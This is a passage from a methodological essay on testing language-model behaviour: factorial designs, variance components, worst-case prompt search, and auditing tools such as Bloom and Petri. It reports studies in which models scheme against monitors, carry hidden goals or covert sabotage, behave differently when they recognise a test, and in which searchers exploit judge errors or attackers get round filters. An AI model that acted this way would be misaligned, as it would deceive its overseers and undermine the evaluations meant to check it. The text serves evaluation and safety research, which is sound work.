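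The main effect of a feature is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the others. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Let $r_{ab}$ be the elicitation probability when feature $A$ has level $a$ and feature $B$ has level $b$, with levels 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{main effect of } A = \tfrac12\big[(r_{10}-r_{00}) + (r_{11}-r_{01})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction} = (r_{11}-r_{01}) - (r_{10}-r_{00}).$$

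Suppose pressure from the user raises the probability of agreement from 0.05 to 0.15 under the accuracy prompt, and from 0.10 to 0.60 under the satisfaction prompt. The two effects are 0.10 and 0.50, so the main effect of pressure is their average, 0.30, and the interaction is their difference, 0.40. The main effect is a poor estimate for either system prompt, since it is off by 0.20 in both cases.

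Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. If pressure triples the odds of agreement, it raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.14 and a probability of 0.50 to 0.75, so the effect is the same in odds but differs in percentage points. An and colleagues measured effects on the logarithm of the odds. Insisting that the model ignore conflicting evidence had the largest effect. Pressure generally made models agree more and answer less accurately, but some of the other features had opposite effects on different models. Their regression included interactions between the system prompt and each kind of pressure but not between two kinds of pressure, although the 32 cells contain the data to estimate those too.

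A main effect gives every cell equal weight, even if some combinations almost never occur in practice. But once the tester has an elicitation probability for each cell, they can weight each cell by how often it occurs in a particular product, as long as the test contexts in each cell resemble the product's real ones.

Crossing can also separate features that conventional tests combine. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some prompts tell the model that it is in a replication of a famous psychology experiment, and others present the same task as a routine exercise. The paper crosses this label with three personas and two kinds of material: the textbook version and an invented one with the same structure. Comparing these conditions can show whether a model behaves differently when the prompt names the experiment, a question related to evaluation awareness.

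### When the same scaffold changes one model and not another

A scaffold is the set of prompts and software around a model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with each of four scaffolds, which were only system prompts. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The others asked the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. Each combination answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions, producing 180 transcripts.

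Two coders, who didn't know which system prompt the model had received, scored from 0 to 2 how well each reply helped the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. The table shows the average scores for the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
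| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification prompt raised Claude's score by 1.58 points and left GPT-4o's unchanged. This is an interaction between model and context, like that between genotype and environment in a crop trial. Llama scored higher than Claude with the plain prompt but lower with the verification prompt, so their reaction norms also cross.

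With only 12 questions per cell, the details are uncertain. The differences between Llama's four averages were not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$), and GPT-4o's identical averages are probably partly due to chance. It seems better to say that the prompts had no measurable effect on GPT-4o than to call it "saturated", as Vishwarupe and colleagues do, because its average of 0.33 is far from the maximum. The contrast with Claude is hard to attribute to chance, because all 12 of Claude's replies under the verification prompt received the top score.

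*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a much larger crossed experiment, with six models, four configurations, and 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. One configuration sent each item directly to the model, and the other three used scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In another scaffold, a second instance of the model criticized the answer, which could then be revised. The map-reduce scaffold split the task into smaller questions, answered them separately, and combined the results. After exclusions, Gringras analyzed 60,112 responses. The table shows the share of safe responses with direct prompting and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

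| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Averaged over all models, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Individual models can differ widely from such averages. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the overall rate of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Claude's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8 on the same items.

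The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds may still matter, because the 0.5% measures only the average effect of each scaffold, in which opposite effects cancel. Another 78% of the variance was within cells, where the items differ.

Gringras also found that map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split up the task, even though most of the questions were multiple choice. The format matters a lot on its own. In a separate experiment, 33.7% of answers to multiple-choice sycophancy questions were non-sycophantic, compared with 53.3% when the same questions were open-ended, although an automatic rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce therefore combines the effects of splitting up the task and losing the answer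 options, and part of it may come from the measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 also built most of the test software, but excluding its results still gives a drop of 5.6 points.

### Ten features make 1,024 cells

Ten features with two levels each make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cells, so drawing 100 outputs from each cell takes 102,400 in total. From the 1,024 cell averages, a tester can calculate one overall mean, ten main effects, 45 interactions between two features, and 968 interactions among three or more. If those 968 interactions are negligible, the tester doesn't need most of the cells.

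A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of the cells. Suppose a tester is interested in three features and can afford only four of the eight cells:

| Stakes | User's message | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High | English | English |
| High | Spanish | Spanish |
| Low | English | Spanish |
| Low | Spanish | English |

Each level appears twice, and any two features appear in all four combinations. However, the two languages always match when the stakes are high and never match when the stakes are low. If mismatched languages cause the model to misbehave, the tester will wrongly attribute the misbehavior to low stakes. The main effect of stakes is aliased with the interaction between the two languages, meaning that the design can't separate the two effects.

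This can happen in real experiments too. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested an ethical instruction in groups of agents across 16 languages and reports that its effect reverses depending on the language. But the instruction was always in English, so switching the conversation to another language also created a mismatch between the two.

Testing a larger fraction of the combinations can avoid the worst confusions between effects. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) tested five training settings, rather than context features, in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The researchers coded each setting's two levels as −1 and +1 and set the fifth setting to the product of the other four. Each main effect is then aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. For ten features, a standard design with 128 cells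 offers comparable protection and can estimate all ten main effects and all 45 two-way interactions if interactions among three or more features are negligible.

That assumption is often reasonable for averages but riskier for rare failures. A failure that requires a particular combination of four features will occur in eight of the 128 cells tested, so the tester has a good chance of seeing it. A failure that requires a particular setting of all ten features occurs in only one of the 1,024 cells, and a randomly chosen fraction has a seven in eight chance of missing that cell.

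Designs for prompts can be much sparser. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional instructions for their effect on the mathematics scores of Llama 3.1 8B, with exactly three in each prompt. This allows 455 combinations, of which each design tested only 21. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 pairs are never tested together. Researchers may find instructions that matter individually with such a design, but they can't measure all the interactions between them.

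The simplest alternative is to start from a baseline and change one feature at a time, which takes only 11 contexts for ten features. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) did this in a preliminary experiment with an agent based on Qwen3-235B. In the baseline, where the stakes were high and the environment immediately blocked misaligned tool calls, the agent misbehaved in 79.7% of runs. Lowering the stakes reduced this to 68.4%, while giving the agent the weakest feedback raised it to 93.5%. If the effects were additive, the rate with both changes would be 82.2%, but an experiment that changes one feature at a time never tests the two together. The main experiment used a different baseline for feedback, and the researchers concluded from comparing the two experiments that the effects of features depend on the baseline.

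For features with many possible values, such as the length of a conversation, testing two levels can establish only a straight line. A space-filling design spreads contexts across the whole range. One common version is Latin hypercube sampling, where a tester who wants 100 contexts divides each feature's range into 100 slices and places exactly one context in each slice. This can reveal bends or thresholds, such as the critical day length in maize, that a two-level design would miss.

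In return, the tester gives up the simple comparisons between balanced groups of cells and has to fit a statistical model, which usually assumes that similar contexts produce similar behavior. A hundred contexts also cover little of a ten-dimensional space. Even dividing each feature's range in half gives 1,024 regions, at least 924 of which contain no context. The method also does little for features such as language or the user's role, whose values have no natural order.

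### More contexts or more repeats

A cell is still not a single context. There are thousands of ways to write a high-stakes request from a doctor, and a tester who uses only one of them may mistake the effect of its wording for the effect of high stakes. Suppose the tester draws $C$ contexts independently and takes $k$ outputs from each. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{s_c^2}{C} + \frac{s_e^2}{Ck}.$$

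Here $s_c^2$ is the variance of the elicitation probability between contexts, and $s_e^2$ is the average variance between outputs from the same context. Let $s_c^2 = 0.04$ and $s_e^2 = 0.16$, which fits a behavior with an average-case rate of about 28%. With a budget of 1,000 outputs, 20 contexts with 50 repeats give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{20} + \frac{0.16}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.046,$$

and 1,000 contexts with one output each give

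$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.16}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.014.$$

For the same number of outputs, the second design's standard error is less than a third of the first's. Even unlimited repeats in the first design would only reduce its standard error to 0.045.

If writing a context costs nothing, one output per context is therefore always best for estimating the mean. If a new context costs $a$ and each output costs $b$, the best number of repeats is

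$$k = \sqrt{\frac{s_e^2}{s_c^2}\cdot\frac{a}{b}}.$$

For example, if preparing a realistic agent task takes 25 times the resources of running it once, the formula gives ten repeats. Testers also need some repeats to estimate the two variances separately, and many to learn $r(c)$ for a particular context.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues presented in a 1972 book, gives psychologists a more general version of this calculation for measurements that vary for several reasons at once, such as which questions are on a test and who grades it. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a decision study uses these estimates to calculate how precise other designs would be.

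Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to tests of language models. If we leave out the terms for judges and temperature, the variance with $N$ questions, $V$ wordings of the prompt and $R$ repeats is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qv}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NVR}.$$

The four numerators are the variances due to questions, wordings, the interaction between the two, and residual variation. The wording term shrinks only when the tester adds wordings, so a test with 10,000 questions and one wording can have a misleadingly small error bar.

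How much the wording matters depends on the test. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the terms involving wording for only 2.7%. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget to add new questions first and then new wordings.

In a safety test where three language models judged 141 responses, differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Because the responses were fixed in advance, this isn't evidence that the tested models were insensitive to rewording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that if judges disagree about which system is better, adding more questions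 can't remove the resulting error.

The same theory can measure whether a safety score distinguishes models reliably. The generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between the models' true average scores and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance in comparing them. It is 1 for a perfect comparison and 0 for a useless one. For an overall score on four scaffolds and four benchmarks, Gringras estimates $G$ at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is so wide partly because only five models had complete data. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise the estimate to only 0.51.

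All these calculations assume that the tested contexts are a random sample from a larger population, but they often are not. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three prompting styles as a sample of all common styles. Three styles are enough to notice a large difference but give only a very rough idea of how much styles vary in general.

### Reporting a distribution over prompts

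Multi-prompt evaluation applies this reasoning to wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) traces the approach to several proposals from 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues suggested testing models on many paraphrases of an instruction and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the intended use. For example, a developer who can pick the prompt may care about the best score, while someone comparing models may prefer the average. Polo and colleagues developed an efficient way to estimate quantiles of performance across prompt templates, such as the score that a model exceeds with 95% of them. In 2025, Lior and colleagues studied how many resampled prompts are needed for a stable estimate.

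Later work supports this concern. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared embedding models' published scores with their scores under many alternative prompts. Some BGE models had published scores near the bottom of their distributions, while Qwen3's score on one task was near the top. Ranking these models on one prompt each would therefore treat them unequally. Testing a few prompts may not solve the problem. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluations, especially when the budget was small.

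*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* takes the probability that a model answers a question correctly across different wordings of the question, and studies how this probability varies between questions. An average loses this information. A model that answers every question correctly under half the wordings has the same average as one that answers half the questions correctly under every wording, but the first is much less predictable for a user.

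### Where the features come from

A factorial design can only test features that someone has thought of, and one source of these is theory. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier arguments about what makes an agent likely to scheme, or covertly pursue a misaligned goal. They varied whether the agent has a long-term goal, what pressure it faces, how much its instructions hint at a strategy, and whether monitoring covers nothing, only its actions, or both its actions and its reasoning. Across 400 scenarios and five models, a stated long-term goal had the largest effect. But the researchers had kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when given both a goal and a light hint, which probably makes the goal look more influential than it would be in a fresh set of scenarios.

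A tester could also draw on real conversations. They could represent each one by an embedding, cluster similar ones, and look for the directions in which they differ most, much as Huquet and colleagues did with dairy herds. This would find common kinds of context that nobody had listed. But the clusters may mainly reflect topic, which may not be what changes the model's behavior.

The way information is delivered can affect a model's responses, but a tester listing features by hand could easily overlook it because the content doesn't change. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compared different ways of delivering the same information. Under one condition, the model gave varied responses when the background and the task came in separate messages. It gave the same response every time when both came in one message or when the background came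 in an uploaded file.

The last source is the model's own internal activity. While it processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, look for a direction in this space that tracks a character trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collected pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses and had another language model rate them. They kept the pairs in which the ratings confirmed the intended difference. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average internal activity during the two responses in pair $i$, and there are $n$ pairs, the vector is

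$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_i - N_i).$$

A tester could use such a vector to look for features. For each of many contexts, they would record the activity $h(c)$ just before the model replies and calculate how far it lies along the direction:

$$z(c) = \frac{h(c)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Comparing the contexts with the highest and lowest values might show that the model responds to something unexpected, such as a mention of a competitor. The number $z(c)$ would then work like a breeder's environmental index, because the tester can calculate it before seeing the behavior. It also gives the contexts an order, which their texts don't have.

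Such a direction only suggests a possible cause of the behavior. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues changed the activity along their direction for test prompts, the change did little to reverse the model's underperformance. So a tester still has to vary the suspected feature in a controlled experiment, or change the internal activity directly, and check whether the behavior changes. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

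The tester has to choose a trait before computing its vector. If a different direction controls the failure, two contexts can have the same $z(c)$ and very different elicitation probabilities. The tester can sometimes detect a missing feature because results vary more among contexts with the same levels on every listed feature than random sampling can explain, but only if the missing feature varies within the test set. For example, if a model behaves differently after hours of unsupervised work but every test lasts ten minutes, the difference may not appear in either its behavior or its internal activity during the tests.

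## Searching for the contexts in which a model behaves worst

A tester can search directly for contexts in which a model behaves badly, without choosing features in advance. The tester tries one context, sees how the model behaves, and uses the result to choose the next. This search can find contexts that past conversations and factorial designs would probably miss, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

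### What a search establishes

Suppose a searcher tries $B$ contexts from a permitted set $S$. Here $B$ is the search budget, though a tester may also state the budget in outputs, computing time or hours of work. The search-limited worst-case value is the highest elicitation probability among the contexts tried:

$$W_B(S) = \max_{1 \le i \le B} r(c_i) \le W(S).$$

The worst value found in a search is only a lower bound on the true worst-case value, because the searcher may have missed worse contexts. In the example of the model that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a search that never changed the system prompt would have found a worst value of 0.10 and missed the context with a value of 0.60. How the contexts are chosen matters as well as how many are tried, because a thousand contexts chosen at random are a much weaker search than a thousand chosen by someone who learns from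 each result.

The inequality also assumes that the tester knows each $r(c_i)$ exactly. In practice the tester has only estimates, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Suppose that $r(c)$ is 0.05 in all of 1,000 contexts and the tester draws ten outputs from each. There is about a 64% chance that at least one context will show the behavior four or more times, so the tester will often report a worst case of 0.4 or higher when the true value is 0.05. Drawing fresh outputs from the context with the highest estimate corrects this. It therefore makes sense to draw a few outputs from each of many contexts, and then many fresh outputs from the few that looked worst.

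### The worst of eleven wordings

The weakest kind of search tries several natural versions of the same request and keeps the worst result. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this with varied user requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them to keep the meaning and read naturally. Seven models answered the original request and all ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better, so a score of 50 means the two were equally good.

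The researchers took the lowest of the eleven scores for each request and averaged these over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2 on the original wordings, 54.9 on the best ones and 9.4 on the worst. Larger Llama models did better on average but were no less sensitive to the wording. The table shows how the worst score for Llama-2-70B-chat depended on the number of wordings tried.

| Wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
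|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 9.4 |

The worst score falls more and more slowly as wordings are added. From the eighth on, the $n$th wording lowers it by about $6/n$ points, and drops of that size would add up without limit if they continued. They must stop at some point because the score can't go below zero, but eleven wordings are too few to tell where. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases sufficient because the curve levels off, but it seems safer to treat 9.4 as the worst score among eleven wordings than as the model's lower limit.

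The researchers found no reliable way to predict which wordings are bad before running the model, so a searcher has to try them on the model in question. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama models in only about 2% of cases, and almost no wording was the worst for all seven models. The prompt's perplexity didn't predict the score, and a small network trained on Llama-2-7B's internal activity did little better than chance. When the researchers showed models the best and worst wordings and asked which would lead to a better answer, the most successful model chose correctly 59% of the time.

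Newer models look much more stable in the study by Romanou and colleagues, where the worst kind of paraphrase cost Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.4 points of accuracy. But the two studies take the worst case at different stages. Romanou and colleagues average over all questions for each kind of paraphrase and then pick the worst kind, while Cao and colleagues pick the worst wording for each request and then average. If $f_{ij}$ is the failure rate on question $i$ with wording $j$, and there are $N$ questions, then

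$$\max_j \frac1N\sum_i f_{ij} \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i \max_j f_{ij}.$$

Suppose a model misses ten of 100 questions with one wording and ten different ones with another. Its worst accuracy is 90% if the same wording is used for every question, but 80% if the worse wording is chosen for each question. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, the result depended on the template for 27% of the questions, so picking the worst template for each question instead of the best would lower accuracy by 27 points.

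Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier than the originals, because they standardize the language. If so, a search that uses them will be weaker than one that uses real people's wordings.

Taking the worst of several results also makes scoring errors matter more. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers, and a model answers all eleven wordings well, the chance that at least one answer gets a failing grade is $1 - 0.98^{11}$, or about 20%.

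### Human and automated searchers

People who try to make a system fail can change the whole situation instead of just the wording. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory, which produced eleven case studies of failures. Such a search can find problems that no automatic judge was set up to detect. But people are slow, and a second team might find different problems, so the number of case studies is weak evidence of how many problems remain.

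A language model can do the searching much faster. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models called investigators to write prompts that lead a target model to a specified response. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target's responses, then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. Next, they had the investigator write several prompts for the same response, checked which made the response more probable, and trained it to prefer those. In later rounds, they penalized prompts that resembled earlier ones so that the investigator would keep finding new approaches.

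Training of this kind is difficult when the behavior is rare. If a prompt elicits a behavior in one of every 100,000 outputs, a batch of 1,000 outputs will contain no examples about 99% of the time. The searcher then gets the same score for this prompt as for one a tenth as effective, so it can't learn which is more effective. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes a solution called the propensity bound, or PRBO. A second model proposes responses that would show the behavior, and the searcher's reward depends on how likely the target model is to produce them.

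The simplest version of such a bound covers behaviors that a response either shows or doesn't. Let $p(y \mid c)$ be the target's probability of producing response $y$ in context $c$, and let $q$ be a distribution over responses that all show the behavior. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\log r(c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid c) - \log q(y)\big].$$

If $q$ always proposes the same response, $\log q(y)$ is zero, and the inequality reduces to the fact that the target shows the behavior at least as often as it produces that response. A searcher can use this number to notice that the behavior's probability under a prompt has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000, long before the behavior appears in a sample. The calculation requires the target's probabilities, which are easiest to get for open-weight models. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the PRBO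 to search models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found previously unknown harmful behaviors in response to ordinary-looking prompts.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) reports a later, larger search that found over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six recent open-weight models, ranging from making up a name for the user to encouraging self-harm. One of its two methods gradually changed prompts to bring out a behavior, with access to the model's internals. The other generated and tested prompts in bulk.

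Their searchers also found mistakes in the scoring. The first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, and the search produced responses that exploited such mistakes. This problem also arose with the eleven wordings, but it is worse here because a searcher trained on the judge's verdicts learns to look for the judge's errors. The researchers had people review the search results, revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from theirs, and repeated this until the verdicts consistently matched. They then sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some behaviors occurred in about 1% of responses and others in almost all of them.

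A bad context found this way is only one example, and it doesn't show which part of the context caused the behavior. *Propensity Inference* (2026) notes that critics have called existing research on models' propensities anecdotal and short on clear hypotheses and control conditions. It responds with a preregistered experiment that used over 600,000 samples from 23 models to measure the effects of 12 features of the environment. Schwettmann describes preliminary work that systematically varies features found by a search. Combining searches with designed experiments is useful because a search can find features that nobody had thought to test.

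### How Bloom searches for a specified behavior

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom automates the whole process for a behavior that the researcher describes. It has four stages, each run by a language model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the tool on four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical beliefs.

1. **Understanding.** An agent reads the researcher's description of the behavior, along with any example conversations, and writes an account of how the behavior might come about and why it matters.
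2. **Ideation.** The agent writes detailed scenarios meant to elicit the behavior. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt and any tools.
3. **Rollout.** Another agent plays the user and makes up the tool results. It adapts to the target's replies, and stops when it has elicited the behavior or reached the maximum number of turns.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behavior. A further model then reviews the whole set of conversations.

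Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each of the four behaviors on each of 16 models, or 19,200 conversations in all. The rates generally varied little across the sets.

The elicitation rate is an average over conversations that another model wrote and steered to provoke the behavior, so it depends on both that model and the target. It is neither an average-case rate for real users nor a worst-case value. Gupta and colleagues say to always report the rate with the settings that produced it.

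They also measured how much the searcher matters. In one experiment, they kept the scenarios the same but varied the model that played the user, and the target had a quirk called "increasing pep". With GPT-5 as the user, the target scored only about one point higher than the same model without the quirk, compared with about six points higher with the other searchers. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent. However, the researchers found GPT-5 better than the others at simulating technical environments, so it isn't a weak searcher in general.

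When the team ran the same scenario five times, the scores were consistent if the scenario nearly always or almost never elicited the behavior, and varied most for scenarios in between. Part of this is unavoidable, because a scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room for variation when the average is near either end. Borderline scenarios are still worth rerunning, because a single run can easily misclassify them.

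On 40 conversations, scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Bloom also ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favor themselves in decisions, and got the same ranking as an existing Anthropic evaluation. However, the researchers had given Bloom example conversations that imitated that evaluation, which weakens this evidence.

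### Planting faults to test the searcher

If a search finds no faults, the tester needs to know whether it would have found one that was there. One way to check is to add faults on purpose and see whether the search finds them. Programmers were already doing this in the 1970s, when they added known bugs to a program and counted how many the testers caught.

Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give a model ten different quirks, one at a time. They hid these prompts from the searcher and the judge, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered one. Bloom clearly separated the altered and unaltered models for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the conversations and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was little difference for Bloom to detect.

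However, Bloom was told which behavior to look for. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent had the harder job of finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

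These rates determine how much a failed search should reassure anyone. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a fault of this kind, and let $d$ be the probability that the searcher finds it if it exists. If the searcher never reports a fault that isn't there, the probability of a fault after a failed search is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 20\%$, if a searcher that finds 13% of such faults finds nothing, the probability of a fault drops only to 18%. A searcher that finds 42% of them lowers it to 13%, and one that finds 90% would lower it to 2.4%. The first search therefore gives almost no reassurance, however many conversations it took.

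The share of planted faults found can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If a searcher finds 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones, it seems to find about three-quarters of the faults. That suggests there are eight real faults in total, so two are still undiscovered.

Both calculations assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and this assumption is the method's weakest point. A quirk written into a system prompt may show up in almost every conversation, while a real fault may need an unusual situation. In early 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its auditing methods can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but this result does not show how well they would catch a model that hides its sabotage. It would be more informative to plant faults that appear in a tenth, a thousandth and a millionth of contexts,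 and report how the success rate falls. At some point every searcher will fail, because Srivastava's bounds imply that testers who see only a model's outputs cannot count on finding a sufficiently well-hidden trigger.

### Which contexts to allow

The result of a search also depends on which contexts the searcher may use. If any context is allowed, the simplest way to get a model to produce a sentence is to ask the model to repeat it. Some of the investigators trained by Li and colleagues learned to rely mostly on this method. For any behavior defined by the text of the output, $W(S)$ is then close to 1 for almost every model that follows instructions, so it no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

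One remedy is to penalize improbable prompts. Let $P(c)$ be the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt. The searcher then looks for the context that maximizes

$$\log r(c) + \lambda \log P(c),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one prompt elicits the behavior 99% of the time but has a probability of $10^{-12}$, and another elicits it 5% of the time and has a probability of $10^{-6}$. Without a penalty, the searcher prefers the first. With any $\lambda$ above about 0.22, it prefers the second.

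When $\lambda = 1$, the searcher maximizes $r(c)P(c)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the probability that $c$ was the prompt, given that the behavior occurred. The searcher is then looking for the most likely origin of a failure instead of the most dangerous context. Li and colleagues point out a similar connection for their own objective, which rewards both fluency and diversity. They include diversity because fluency alone doesn't solve the problem of repetition, since a request to repeat something can be good English. The probability of a text is also an imperfect measure of how likely a user is to send it, partly because it penalizes long prompts, which may be common in real use.

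Auditors can instead restrict $S$ directly. Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehavior in artificial conversations, uses an auditor model to talk to the target and a judge to score the result. Because Petri is meant for exploration, the auditor model can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor model's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it is too implausible. It also revised many of the starting instructions to add concrete details and make the opportunities for misbehavior less obvious.

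For Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the conversations and found that some models had missed the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and among mundane details. This probably explains the drop. In such cases, a lower score reflects the test's design more than the model's behavior.

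Removing contexts from $S$ can lower the true worst-case value $W(S)$ but cannot raise it. It can still raise the search-limited value $W_B(S)$, because the searcher no longer uses its budget on contexts that the model recognizes as tests.

Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. The third version has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by running the target inside its real scaffold, with the system prompt and tools it would have in production (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). Petri also now works with Bloom, which writes the scenarios that Petri carries out (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

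Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested how much more realistic coding audits become when the auditor is given real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' realism win rate, which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. The models may not have been adjusting this behavior to the test, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognize.

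Realistic audits can still produce results that are hard to compare. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor by default invents new surroundings for each run. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore differ in unintended ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in behavior.

### Attackers don't have to be plausible

One objection to these restrictions is that attackers don't follow them. Someone who wants a model to do harm can send text that no ordinary user would write, and can keep trying for months. A search limited to plausible contexts offers no protection against such a person.

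How serious this is depends on the failure. If a model encourages self-harm, the main victims are people in distress who send ordinary messages, so it makes sense to search those messages first. For help with a crime, whether the output gives the attacker something they didn't already have matters far more than how strange the prompt looks. That criterion would be a better restriction for this purpose than plausibility, because it rules out requests to repeat a text the attacker already has but allows strings of gibberish.

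Li and colleagues note that gibberish prompts are easy to detect and defend against. A filter that blocks them shrinks the set of contexts that reach the model, but attackers can look for ways around it. The tester should therefore search the whole product, including its filters, and report how much effort the search took. A company can compare a result such as "no success in 200 hours of expert work" with the effort it expects from attackers. This comparison may still be too optimistic, because an attacker who succeeds can share the method, and others can then use it with almost no effort.

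The objection seems right about security, but searching plausible contexts is still useful. An attacker can use plausible contexts as well as implausible ones, so an attacker can also trigger any failure found in a plausible context. However, good behavior in plausible contexts doesn't show that a model is safe against attack.

### Exploited responses in animals

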